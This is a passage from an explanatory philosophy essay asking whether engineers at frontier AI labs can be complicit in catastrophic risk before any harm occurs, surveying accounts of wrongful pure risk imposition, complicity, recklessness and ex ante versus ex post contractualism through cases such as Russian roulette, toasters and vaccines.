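# Can employees of frontier AI labs be complicit in catastrophic risk before any harm occurs?

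## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Complicity is responsibility that comes from involvement in someone else's wrong. A bank robber's getaway driver is a standard example in law, and moral philosophers extend the idea to suppliers, investors and employees. The question of who is complicit usually arises after someone has been harmed. It arises earlier for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI systems, because some critics hold that these companies wrong everyone by exposing them to a chance of global catastrophe. If the critics are right, the companies' employees may already share in a wrong, even though the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen.

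### The two cases

A man borrows a revolver from a friend, who knows he means to load one of its six chambers, spin the cylinder, point the gun at a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger, for fun. He does this, and the hammer falls on an empty chamber. He never does it again, and the stranger never learns of it.

Philosophers who write about risk have discussed many versions of a case in which someone plays Russian roulette on another person. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (2024), Maheshwari has Bill play it on Joe, who is asleep. She expects most people to agree that Bill acts wrongly whether or not the gun fires, but philosophers disagree about why. It matters that the victim sleeps through the game, because learning about it could harm him. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022), Bowen points out that a victim who heard about it the next morning might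 become frightened, buy a lock or move house. Bowen sets these real harms aside to consider the risk alone.

The friend is harder to judge. If the gun had fired, almost everyone would call him an accomplice to a killing. But the chamber was empty and nobody was killed, so if he is complicit in anything, it must be the shooter's act of putting the stranger in danger.

An engineer at a frontier lab works on training runs, the long computations in which an AI model learns from data. She believes her company might cause a global catastrophe, but she does not set its strategy or decide what it releases. Nothing catastrophic has happened. Is she complicit in anything today?

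The lab corresponds loosely to the shooter, and the engineer to the friend. The shooter endangers someone only for his own amusement, while a lab can point to benefits it expects from its systems. The lab's risk is also harder to calculate, because nobody can count the ways an AI system might fail as they can count a revolver's chambers. The friend handed over a finished weapon for one known use, whereas the engineer contributes to a product that many people build. Finally, we know that the revolver game ended without harm, but we don't yet know whether the lab's work will.

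### Principals and accomplices

A principal is the person or organisation that commits a wrong. An accomplice shares responsibility for that wrong by contributing to it. *Complicity and Causality* (2007), by the legal philosopher Gardner, explains that both affect what happens, but the accomplice does so by affecting what the principal does. If the revolver had fired, the shooter would have killed the stranger, and the friend would have been an accomplice to the killing.

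This would hold even if the shooter could easily have found another gun. Gardner gives the example of a person who lends tools to a burglar who could have got into the house without them. The lender is complicit because the tools did help. If the burglar never uses them, the lender has only tried to help, which may still be wrong but is not complicity. So the friend is complicit only because the shooter used the friend's revolver.

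Legal codes add conditions about what the helper knew and how much the help mattered. For example, *Section 2.06* of the Marshall Islands criminal code, as reproduced by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), counts anyone who knowingly and substantially facilitates another person's offence as an accomplice. Everyday usage is looser, and Busby (2008), in *Analyzing Complicity in Risk*, notes that dictionary meanings range from being an accomplice to a crime to mere association with a questionable act. Under the weakest meaning, every lab employee would be complicit by definition, including the canteen staff, so the question about the engineer needs the stronger meaning, which requires her to contribute to the wrong.

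Busby does speak of complicity in risk itself. He means people whose actions contribute to a risk although they are neither its main agents nor its official managers. He is mainly interested in people who help create dangers they face themselves, such as trespassers on a railway. The engineer is in the same position, since a global catastrophe would affect her too.

### Risk and recklessness

In most of this literature, a risk is a probability of harm, and a risk imposition is an act that exposes others to a risk. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) describes risking as raising the likelihood of harm by more than a trivial amount. Placani considers only people who have not consented, because consent can remove the wrong. She also distinguishes intending to create danger from intending to do harm. Her example is the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles in the drivers' path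 to make the race more exciting, but who would be devastated by a crash. The shooter likewise plays for the thrill and doesn't want anyone to die. The lab's critics don't need to claim that it wants a catastrophe either. Placani's own argument deals only with people who intend the harm, so it doesn't cover the shooter or the lab.

"Raising the likelihood of harm" is too broad a definition of imposing a risk, because the friend also raised the stranger's chance of dying when he lent the gun. If every such contribution counted as imposing the risk, the friend would be a principal, the engineer might be one too, and the question of complicity would disappear. Gardner addresses the same problem with deaths. A wrong of "acting with fatal consequences" would cover everyone who helped bring about the death, whereas killing covers only the killer. The case against the engineer uses a similarly narrow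 sense of imposing a risk, modelled on killing. The shooter imposes the risk by pulling the trigger, and the friend contributes to his doing so.

A pure risk is an imposed risk that never turns into the harm risked. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021) uses a narrower definition, which also requires that the victim be unaware of the danger. The risk to the sleeping stranger fits both definitions. The public's exposure to AI would often not meet Rowe's, because many people know of the danger and some of them are afraid. Their fear is itself a harm, so it must be set aside when asking whether risk alone can be a wrong. A risk can be called pure only in hindsight. An observer can call the revolver's risk pure because the trigger has been pulled and the chamber was empty. The engineer faces a risk that is still open and may or may not turn out to be pure. Calling her complicit today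 implies that her complicity can be judged before anyone knows whether the harm will occur.

People also mean different things by "probability". Evidence-based risk is the probability of harm that the evidence available at the time supports. Objective risk is the probability fixed by the facts, whatever anyone knew. Rowe gives an example in which the two differ. Beth loads a six-shooter with one round, which she reasonably believes is a bullet but is actually a blank, and aims at a man on a park bench. The evidence-based risk of killing him is one in six, but the objective risk is zero.

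Even the risk from pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers can be understood in two ways. Many philosophers interpret objective probability as long-run frequency, which makes the risk one in six if the cylinder is spun before each pull. But once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet is in a definite chamber, and someone who could see inside would put the risk at either zero or certainty. Vermont law has moved between these two ideas. In *State v. Emilo* (1985), the state's highest court held that reckless endangerment required actual danger, not merely apparent danger. The current statute, *Recklessly endangering another person* in Vermont Statutes Online, requires courts to presume danger whenever a person knowingly points a firearm at another, whether or not it is loaded.

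The engineer's belief differs from both kinds of risk. She might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten because she has studied the question carefully, or because she feels pessimistic. Evidence-based risk depends on what a reasonable person in her position would conclude. The philosopher John Oberdiek develops an account of this kind in *Imposing Risk*. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, he holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, within the limits of what they can find out. On that view, a company cannot lower the risk it imposes by choosing not to investigate.

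Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's interests. Under the stricter definition in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have seen such a risk but did not is negligent. Causing a result knowingly requires being aware that it is practically certain. By that standard, the shooter does not knowingly kill anyone even if the gun goes off, because the odds were one in six. The engineer does not know that a catastrophe will come either, but she can know that there is a risk of one.

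"Unjustifiable" is a separate condition from the size of the danger. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, quoting the Model Penal Code's drafters, notes that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the risk serves a proper purpose, as in surgery. A lab that admits the danger but denies being reckless is claiming that the risk is justified in this way.

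### Two uses of "ex ante" and "ex post"

These Latin phrases mean "from before" and "from after", and writers on risk use them for two different things.

In their plainer use, "ex ante" and "ex post" name the time from which someone judges an act. Ex ante assessment is based on the prospects people faced when the agent acted, and ex post assessment is based on the outcomes they ended up with. The shooter exposed the stranger to a one-in-six chance of death, judged ex ante, though the stranger had an undisturbed night, judged ex post. People can use the terms this way whatever moral theory they hold.

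"Ex ante" and "ex post" also name two versions of contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the complaints individuals could bring against a principle, and risk makes it unclear how large a complaint is. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), by Rüger, says that in the ex ante version, each person's claim depends on the expected value a policy gives that person beforehand. In the ex post version, claims depend on the outcomes people will end up with under the policy.

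Suppose a vaccine will protect a million children from a mild illness but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which one. An ex ante contractualist weighs each child's one-in-a-million chance of death against the benefit of protection. An ex post contractualist considers the child who will die and, on a simple version of the view, gives that child's complaint the full weight of a death.

A judgment can be ex ante in one of these senses and not the other. An official who knows that some child will die can reason as an ex post contractualist before the first injection, even though her judgment is ex ante in its timing. So someone can hold that the shooter did wrong the moment he pulled the trigger and still reject ex ante contractualism. Contractualists also face the choice between evidence-based and objective risk. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) defends an "objective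 ex ante" version of contractualism, which discounts complaints by objective risk.

### The argument to be tested

The case for saying that the engineer is complicit now has four premises.

1. Imposing a risk on others can be a complete wrong, even if the harm risked never occurs.
2. The lab commits that wrong by imposing an unjustified risk of catastrophe.
3. Complicity requires a wrong by a principal. It does not require that the wrong result in harm.
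4. The engineer contributes to the lab's wrong, and knows enough about it to share responsibility.

If all four are true, she is complicit whatever happens later. "Complete" means that imposing the risk is enough for the wrong to have occurred. The risk must be "unjustified" because many risky acts are only pro tanto wrong, meaning that a moral reason counts against them but stronger reasons may outweigh it. Maheshwari's example is driving to work, which puts others at some risk but which most people think is permissible because of its benefits. If a lab's reasons for imposing a risk were strong enough, its act would also be permissible, and there would be no wrong for the engineer to be complicit in.

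Philosophers disagree about whether risk alone can be a complete wrong. Placani reports that the legal theorist Heidi Hurd rejects the idea because she thinks treating a risk of wrong as itself a wrong is circular. Those who accept it disagree about what makes imposing a risk wrong, and several say that being put at risk is already a harm. Accepting the idea does not require this view, since Rowe denies that risk is a harm but still allows that imposing one can be wrongful.

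People dispute the premise about the lab on both factual and moral grounds. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what the benefits are worth, and whether one company adds to a danger that its rivals would create anyway. A reader can therefore condemn the shooter and still think the lab is innocent.

It is also unsettled whether someone can be complicit in a wrong that consists only of risk. Gardner requires a contribution to a principal's wrong, and his examples are mostly burglary, kidnapping, torture and killing, in which a victim suffers the wrong. Busby speaks freely of complicity in risk, but he offers it as a broad notion to help people manage risks, not as a test for condemning anyone.

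What the engineer contributes and knows depends partly on her own job and beliefs, so the answer might differ for a colleague. People also dispute how much knowledge complicity requires. Busby discusses a man who sold a gun to the killers in the Columbine High School shooting. According to one legal scholar, the man was at worst reckless about what they would do. The court convicted him only under a narrow law on gun sales to minors, but Busby finds it very hard to believe that he was not morally complicit at all.

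## Is it wrong to impose a risk that never turns into harm?

The case against the engineer depends on the claim that the shooter had already committed a complete wrong when the hammer fell on an empty chamber. Why that was wrong also determines which other risks are wrong to impose. If imposing a risk is wrong only when it frightens someone, the shooter did nothing wrong, because the stranger slept through it. But any explanation broad enough to make his act wrong may also make it wrong to drive a car or make toast, since both put other people at some risk.

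### Is the risk itself a harm?

Perhaps the shooter did harm the stranger, because being at risk is itself a harm. This would be convenient, because moral theory already relies heavily on harm. Bowen gives three examples. Many people think the state may restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others. On many theories, a right is more important the worse the harm it protects against. And force used in defence must be proportionate to the harm it averts. So if the stranger was harmed, it is easy to explain why a passer-by would have been allowed to knock the gun out of the shooter's hand.

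Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Placani argue that a risk can itself be a harm. They follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a setback to a person's interests, but each names a different interest that risk sets back.

Finkelstein holds that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. They prefer not to face a chance of harm, and she thinks frustrating this preference makes them worse off. If someone points a loaded revolver at a stranger's head, the stranger is worse off on her view while it is there, even if he doesn't know about it, because he would have preferred not to have it pointed at him.

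Bowen objects that not every frustrated preference makes a person worse off. Suppose Dan wants it to snow so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he stays at home. The snow does Dan no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. In the same way, most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, and the stranger did avoid harm. A few people may dislike being at risk for its own sake, and Finkelstein could say that the shooter would harm them. But the shooter would do the same thing to them as to everyone else, and it is hard to believe that the wrong depends on such an unusual preference. A newborn baby has no preferences about risk, yet playing the game on a baby would be just as bad.

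Oberdiek bases his account on autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he thinks people are autonomous only if they have enough worthwhile options. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps into the trap, it takes away the option of walking there safely. Similarly, if a bullet just misses someone's head, one step to the left would have killed him, so for that moment he was not free to move safely.

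Oberdiek's explanation works better when the victim is out walking than when he is asleep. Bowen asks what valuable option the shooter takes away from someone who is not choosing anything. Placani imagines a gunman firing at a person in a coma, which would still be wrong even though the victim has no freedom of movement to lose. Even when the victim is awake, she thinks the explanation misses how serious the act is, because people who survive an attempted murder don't mainly complain that their movement was restricted. Oberdiek's account also has trouble with degrees of risk. If the possibility of harm is enough to close off a path, then a trap that works once in two hundred times closes it as completely as one that works half the time.

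Placani appeals instead to dignity. She argues that someone who sets out to harm another person treats her as a target, which denies her equal moral standing and sets back her interest in being treated with respect, even if the victim never finds out. This argument does not strictly cover the shooter, who wanted only a thrill. But Placani allows that reckless risks may also violate dignity, and risking a sleeping man's life for fun seems a likely example.

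One objection is that this view counts some harms twice. If the gun had fired, it would seem odd to say the stranger suffered both death and a separate harm of having been at risk of it. Placani answers that the death would absorb the earlier harm, as a plant includes the seed it grew from.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry also objects that a person is harmed only by a setback to a core interest, such as life, health or dignity. On his view, the interest in not being put at risk merely derives from these, so setting it back is not a harm. Placani replies that Perry simply assumes that imposing a risk sets back no core interest. She has argued that some risks set back dignity, which Perry himself counts as a core interest.

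### Rowe's two arguments

Rowe argues that a risk cannot be a harm, whether it is a matter of someone's evidence or of objective probability.

His argument about evidence uses the example of Beth again. Her revolver holds only a blank, which she mistakes for a bullet. The one-in-six risk to the man on the park bench exists only as an estimate in her mind. A risk harms him only if it sets back one of his interests, and an estimate in someone else's mind cannot do that.

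Oberdiek could reply that the interest in having safe options is not a physical one, so it can be set back without anything touching the man. Rowe answers that a trap makes a path unsafe, whereas Beth's belief makes nothing unsafe. If the man noticed the gun, he might be terrified, but then the harm would come from his fear.

An objective risk exists outside anyone's mind, so Rowe needs a different argument for it. He imagines that Beth has connected a gun to a lottery machine containing twenty balls. The gun is aimed at Adam, who knows nothing about it, and will fire if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, there should be a time when it does so. It can't be when Beth builds the machine, because there is no risk until she turns it on. It also can't be when a ball comes out, because by then the result is settled.

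That leaves the time when the balls are spinning. Suppose someone who knows all the causes at work can predict with certainty that ball 13 will not come out. Her knowledge does not affect the machine, so the objective risk is unchanged. But a guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine turned off. If the risk were itself a harm, removing it would be worth paying something. One could object that real guardians can't predict the draw, but then the supposed harm depends on what people know, and Rowe has already argued that this kind of risk cannot be a harm.

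The argument assumes that an outcome can have an objective probability even when its causes determine it in advance. Rowe says the writers he criticises share this assumption. It applies to a revolver, whose cylinder obeys ordinary mechanics, but would not apply to a gun that fires when a radioactive atom decays, if such decay is truly random, because nobody could then predict the result. His case against objective risk is therefore less general than his case against risk as a matter of evidence.

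He doesn't need the assumption to answer Placani. Beth shows contempt for the man on the bench even though her gun holds only a blank. If her contempt harms the man, it does so without any objective risk, so the harm comes from her wrongful act rather than from risk.

These objections leave only the harms people suffer when they learn of a risk, such as fear or the cost of protecting themselves. These harms can make it wrong to impose a risk, but the stranger suffered none of them. If the shooter wronged the stranger, he did so without harming him. Rowe thinks such a wrong is less serious because the risk is not a harm.

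### Is risking wrong because the harm would be wrong?

Most people would say the shooter did wrong because he could have killed the man. Maheshwari builds her theory, Unificationism, on this answer. She explains why it is wrong to risk doing something by pointing to why it would be wrong to do it. This also explains why it is worse to risk killing someone than to risk bruising him.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1980s work on risk is a starting point for much of this debate, argued that when the chamber is empty, there is no act of harming to explain why the shooter did wrong. Maheshwari replies that Thomson overlooks the difference between particular and general moral facts. There is no particular fact that this man wrongly killed this stranger, because the stranger is alive. But it is still a general fact that killing is wrong, whatever happens when someone pulls a trigger.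 She compares risking a death to attempting murder. A failed attempt is wrong because murder is wrong, even though no murder took place.

Tom Parr and Adam Slavny had proposed a similar theory in 2019. In a line that Maheshwari quotes, they say that people who impose risks do wrong "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes". On their view, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of whatever would make the act itself wrong. For example, if killing the stranger would be wrong because it would violate his right to life, then firing at him is wrong because it makes that violation more likely.

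Maheshwari thinks this explanation fails when an act would be wrong because of the agent's intentions. If the shooter had wanted the stranger to die, he would already have had that intention when he fired, so it makes no sense to say that firing made the intention more probable. She also objects that risking a wrong just means raising its probability, so raising the probability can't explain why risking is wrong.

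Maheshwari's own theory avoids these problems because it makes a weaker claim. It also accounts for the case of Beth's blank, because killing is wrong whether or not her gun could have killed anyone. But the theory doesn't specify how large a risk has to be before it is wrong to impose it. Maheshwari notes that it can be right to give a starving person food that carries a slight risk of food poisoning, but wrong to give him food that is certain to make him ill. So which risks are acceptable must depend on something besides the wrongness of the harm.

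It is also unclear whether the theory shows that the shooter wronged the stranger in particular, because the principle that killing is wrong doesn't mention a victim. A defender could add that killing wrongs the person who dies, and that risking it therefore wrongs the person who might have died. But someone who doubts that risk alone can wrong anyone would deny the second step.

### A right not to be put at risk

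If people have a right not to be put at risk, the shooter clearly wronged the stranger by infringing his right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that the revolver game looks like the infringement of a right because no amount of fun could justify it, the victim or a bystander could use force to stop it, and punishing the shooter afterwards would be legitimate. The stranger was unharmed, so the right can't be the ordinary right not to be harmed, and it is natural to suppose that he also had a right not to be put at risk. Thomson saw the appeal of such a right but, as Bowen notes, did not think people have it.

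The main problem is that almost everything people do puts someone at risk. When a man makes toast, there is perhaps a one-in-billions chance that he will start a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every risk of death, the man infringes it each time he uses his toaster.

One might limit the right to risks above a threshold, such as one in 500,000. Smith describes a version of the revolver game in which the risk is below this threshold. The shooter puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeping man. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, but the game still seems to infringe his rights, and he would not have to accept it just because the shooter owned many guns.

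A threshold also gives odd results when a risk is spread over many people. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being poisoned. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. Assuming that these risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is poisoned is

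1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If a risk infringes someone's right only above a threshold set between one in a million and one in a thousand, dumping in the pond infringes the neighbour's right but dumping in the river infringes nobody's, even though dumping in the river is far more likely to poison someone.

McCarthy therefore gives up the threshold and accepts that every risk infringes a right. He argues that this is less alarming than it sounds, because infringing a right can be permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a neighbour's medicine without asking if that is the only way to survive. On his view, making toast also infringes the neighbour's right, but the reasons for doing it are strong enough to make it permissible.

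Smith finds this hard to accept, because a right that can be overridden by someone's wish for toast is not worth much. McCarthy also needs to explain why making toast is permissible but playing the game with 100,000 revolvers is not. Following a suggestion by Thomson, he says the shooter intends to impose a risk, whereas the man making toast merely foresees that he will impose one.

Smith gives two counterexamples to this. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays the game with 100,000 revolvers on his neighbour. He agrees only because he wants the toast, and has no wish to put his neighbour at risk. He seems hardly better than someone who plays for the danger itself. In the other, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster only because it puts his neighbour at some tiny risk. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd to break his fingers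 to stop him.

### Smith's alternative to probability

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by whether the harm would need special explanation if it happened. If the shooter had killed the stranger, the death would have needed none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and the one under the hammer was as normal a place for it as any other. This would be true however many revolvers he had chosen from. Similarly, a particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable but needs no special explanation. If making toast killed the neighbour, however, people would want to know how the fire started, why it spread and why nobody put it out.

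On this account, the more abnormal it would be for an act to cause harm, the lower the risk. Smith ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone, by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act. In the revolver game, both ranks are zero, so the abnormality is zero and the risk is as high as it can be. If the neighbour dies only in worlds seven ranks less normal than an ordinary morning with a toaster, the abnormality is seven and the risk is low.

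Smith then proposes that each person has a right that others not act in ways that make harm to that person insufficiently abnormal. With a suitable threshold for abnormality, playing the game infringes this right even with 100,000 revolvers, but making toast does not. Smith accepts that adding revolvers makes the game less dangerous in one sense, and he thinks probability and abnormality each capture part of what people mean by risk.

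The new measure also helps with the chemical case. If dumping the chemical in the river would poison someone in one of the most normal worlds, then whoever is poisoned in that world is at high risk. So the risk to the group cannot be high while the risk to every member is low. If every resident could normally be exposed to a harmful dose, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights.

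But suppose a high fence and strict trespass laws keep people away from the river. A poisoning would now need a special explanation, such as why the victim climbed the fence. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical might then infringe nobody's rights, even if there are so many people downstream that someone will probably be poisoned. He says that anyone who still thinks it would be worse to use the river than the pond needs to appeal to something other than individual rights. The same reasoning could favour an AI company with several layers of safeguards. If a catastrophe could happen only after the safeguards all failed in unexpected ways, it might count as abnormal even if it was not very improbable.

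It is not obvious why normalcy should matter morally in this way, and Smith offers only a tentative reason. If making toast led to a death, faulty wiring or a gas leak would be part of the cause, so the man would not be fully responsible. The shooter would be fully responsible for killing the stranger, no matter how many revolvers he had started with.

The result can also depend on how one describes an act, which Smith recognises as an unsolved problem in harder cases. For example, it is true both that Beth fired a revolver with a round in one of its six chambers and that she fired a revolver containing only a blank. A death would have been a normal result under the first description, but would have needed a great deal of explaining under the second.

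### The sceptic's case

A sceptic who accepts the arguments against treating risk as a harm can go further and deny that the shooter wronged the stranger. On this view, to wrong someone is to do something to him, and the stranger's life is exactly as it would have been if the shooter had stayed at home. In Beth's case, the man was never even in danger. The sceptic can agree that the shooter cared too little about another person's life and reasoned badly about how to act. These are good reasons to think less of him and to take away his guns, but they don't show that he did anything to the stranger.

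The sceptic can also explain why the shooter seems to have wronged the stranger. A game that kills one sleeping person in six is worth banning. It makes sense to stop people who are about to play it and to punish those who do, because this saves lives, even if the survivors weren't wronged. The sceptic doesn't need a threshold to separate the shooter's risk from the risk of using a toaster either, because on this view neither wrongs anyone if it comes to nothing.

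The sceptic can also argue, as Hurd does, that it is circular to call risking itself a wrong. As Placani reports the argument, to risk is always to risk some wrong, so the wrong cannot be the risking itself.

If the sceptic is right, the case against the engineer fails at the start, because her company has not wronged anyone merely by exposing them to a risk. The company might still be reckless, and its managers might care far too little about other people's lives.

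Hurd's objection that Maheshwari's theory is circular is the easiest to answer. Placani points out that risking a wrong and committing it are different wrongs. Maheshwari uses the wrongness of killing to explain why risking a killing is wrong, but not the reverse, so her theory is not circular.

The claim that a wrong must make some difference to the victim's life is more serious, but it seems too strong. Suppose someone secretly reads a friend's diary, tells nobody and never uses what he learned. Most people would say he wronged her, even though her life goes on as before. Or suppose a man breaks a promise, and by luck this benefits the woman he made it to. Placani, drawing on Feinberg, says that he still set back her interest in being able to determine her own future. But if such a slight interest is enough to make the act a wrong, the stranger's interest in not being used for a game should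 be enough too. The sceptic therefore can't rule out a right against risk just because the stranger's life was unaffected, though these examples don't prove that people have one.

The sceptic also has to explain why some risks justify force and others do not, and Smith's toaster cases make this difficult. The man who switches on his toaster to endanger his neighbour has a worse motive than the man who plays the revolver game for a slice of toast, yet a bystander may use force only against the player. Character therefore can't explain the difference. Neither can the number of lives that force would save, because with enough revolvers the game is no more likely to kill anyone than the toaster. The best explanation seems to be that the player does something to his neighbour that the man with the toaster does not. A sceptic can reply that people are simply used to toasters and horrified by guns.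 Smith's argument depends on intuitions about unusual cases, and it will not persuade anyone who doesn't share them.

The sceptic's position is most plausible in the case of Beth's blank, where there was no objective danger. Rowe and Maheshwari both think Beth acted wrongly, but agreeing with them means accepting that an act can be wrong because of the evidence the agent had. In the case of the revolver with a real bullet, it is more plausible that the shooter wronged the stranger than that he merely showed bad character.

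### When the wrong is complete

On every account except the sceptic's, the shooter has already done wrong once he pulls the trigger, even though the chamber was empty. Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani would each say that a risk harms its victim as soon as he is exposed to it, although it is hard to explain on their accounts what harm the sleeping stranger suffered. For Parr and Slavny, and for Maheshwari, the shooter acts wrongly in taking the risk. On a rights-based account, he does so by infringing the stranger's right not to be put at risk. Contractualists can agree that he acts wrongly, provided they judge the act by the prospects people faced at the time. The sceptic thinks the shooter would have wronged the stranger only if the gun had fired.

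An act can be a complete wrong before anyone can tell that it is. If only objective risks can be wrongs, then Beth did not wrong the man on the bench, but she could not have known this until she discovered the blank. Similarly, the engineer's company might have systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, for reasons nobody yet understands, and it would then not be imposing the risk its critics fear. If evidence-based risk is enough, whether the company is imposing a risk depends only on what people could reasonably know today. Maheshwari's theory allows for this because it applies even when the danger was never real.

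However, her theory establishes only that imposing a risk is pro tanto wrong, which means that strong enough reasons can justify it. McCarthy likewise thinks that infringing the right against risk can be permissible. The shooter had no reason that could justify his game, but a company that develops AI claims to have several.

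## Should a risk to everyone be judged before or after the outcome?

Contractualists judge whether the reasons for imposing a risk are good enough by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, a person can reasonably reject a principle, roughly, if it burdens her more than some alternative would burden anyone else.

Under contractualism, people may complain only on their own behalf. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. No single viewer's loss would be comparable to Jones's suffering, so a contractualist would rescue him however many millions are watching. A utilitarian would add up the viewers'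 disappointments and, if there were enough viewers, leave him there.

Ex ante contractualists hold that each person's complaint against a risky policy is their chance of being harmed, while ex post contractualists hold that it is the harm itself.

### A counterexample to each view

The usual counterexample to the ex post view comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them all the same vaccine. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of recovering completely and a 0.1% chance of dying. An ex post contractualist knows that about a thousand children will die from the virus if the doctors choose the risky vaccine. Death is worse than a paralysed leg, so she must choose the safe one.

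Most people would choose the risky vaccine. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger illustrates why by scoring a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, and the safe one 8. A doctor concerned with only one child would choose the risky vaccine for her, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Even if a child died, the doctor could truthfully say that she had done what was best for that child when she had to choose.

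The ex ante view also has a counterexample, which Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) takes from Scanlon. Suppose a rule allows scientists to pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everyone has a small chance of being picked and a large chance of benefiting from the research, so the rule could improve everyone's prospects. If it did, an ex ante contractualist would seemingly have to accept it. Scanlon originally favoured the ex post view for this reason, though he later changed his mind.

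Frick replies that a rule must be justifiable to each person at every stage of carrying it out. By the time the scientists start an experiment, their unwilling subject is certain to suffer pain, and they cannot justify it to her by pointing out that her risk was small earlier.

Rüger offers a case that this reply doesn't cover. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced and one ordinary. A bystander must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25. The reinforced glass will stop the bullets but shatter, leaving those hostages disfigured, with lives worth 9.5. If the bystander can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist would save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected score of about 9.62,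 against 9.52 for shooting at the others. Frick's view therefore permits letting him shoot at the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the glass is opaque.

Steuwer's "objective" version of the ex ante view avoids this result. Zeta is already in the ordinary box, so she faces certain death even if nobody knows her name. Steuwer therefore gives her complaint full weight. He would discount it only if a truly random process had yet to select the victim.

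### Suikkanen's synthesis

Suikkanen tries to keep the advantages of both views. He compares people's complaints after the outcome, but lets them complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. If someone plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain that he was put at serious risk. If it does fire, he has two complaints, one about his death and one about the risk. Contractualists may add these together because both belong to Smith, though they may not combine the complaints of different people.

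Suikkanen hopes to get the right answer about the vaccines by counting complaints about both harm and risk. Under the safe vaccine, every child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of one. Under the risky vaccine, a child who dies can complain about death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk count for enough, a child with a paralysed leg has a stronger combined complaint than a child who dies, and the doctors should choose the risky vaccine.

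But they would have to count for a great deal. On Rüger's scale, a paralysed leg costs a child 2 points and death costs 10. Suppose that a complaint about risk is the expected loss multiplied by some weight *k*. The combined complaints are then

safe vaccine: 2 + 2*k*

risky vaccine, for a child who dies: 10 + 0.01*k*

The complaint against the safe vaccine is stronger only if *k* is more than about 4. With that weight, surviving a game of Russian roulette would give Smith a complaint two-thirds as strong as his complaint about dying, although Suikkanen expects it to be much weaker. Suikkanen doesn't commit to this formula, and a different one might avoid the problem. He argues only that some way of weighing risks will produce the right answers in such cases, whatever they are. This protects his theory from counterexamples, but it also means that the theory can't provide the right answer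 to someone who doesn't already know it.

### A one-in-a-million risk to everyone

In the vaccine, experiment and glass box cases, some people win and others lose. The two views differ on how strong a complaint the losers have. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no winners, so the views may or may not differ in that case.

Suppose a new technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, but the likely outcome depends on how the individual risks are related.

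If the risks are independent, so that one person's death makes nobody else's more likely, the chance that everyone survives is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e^−8,000,

which is effectively zero. The number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,500 and 8,500.

If the risk is perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies and a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people do.

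An ex ante contractualist who judges risks by the available evidence treats the two cases alike, because each person's prospect is the same in both. A one-in-a-million chance of death gives a person only a weak complaint, which a modest benefit could outweigh.

Steuwer's version can give a different answer when the risks are independent. If the technology releases a chemical that is fatal only to people with a certain gene, the people who will die already face certain death, and he gives their complaints full weight. His version makes no difference when the risk is correlated, because everyone is in equal danger. The technology may have a hidden flaw that would kill everyone, or it may be harmless, but until people find out which, they can only judge the risk by the evidence.

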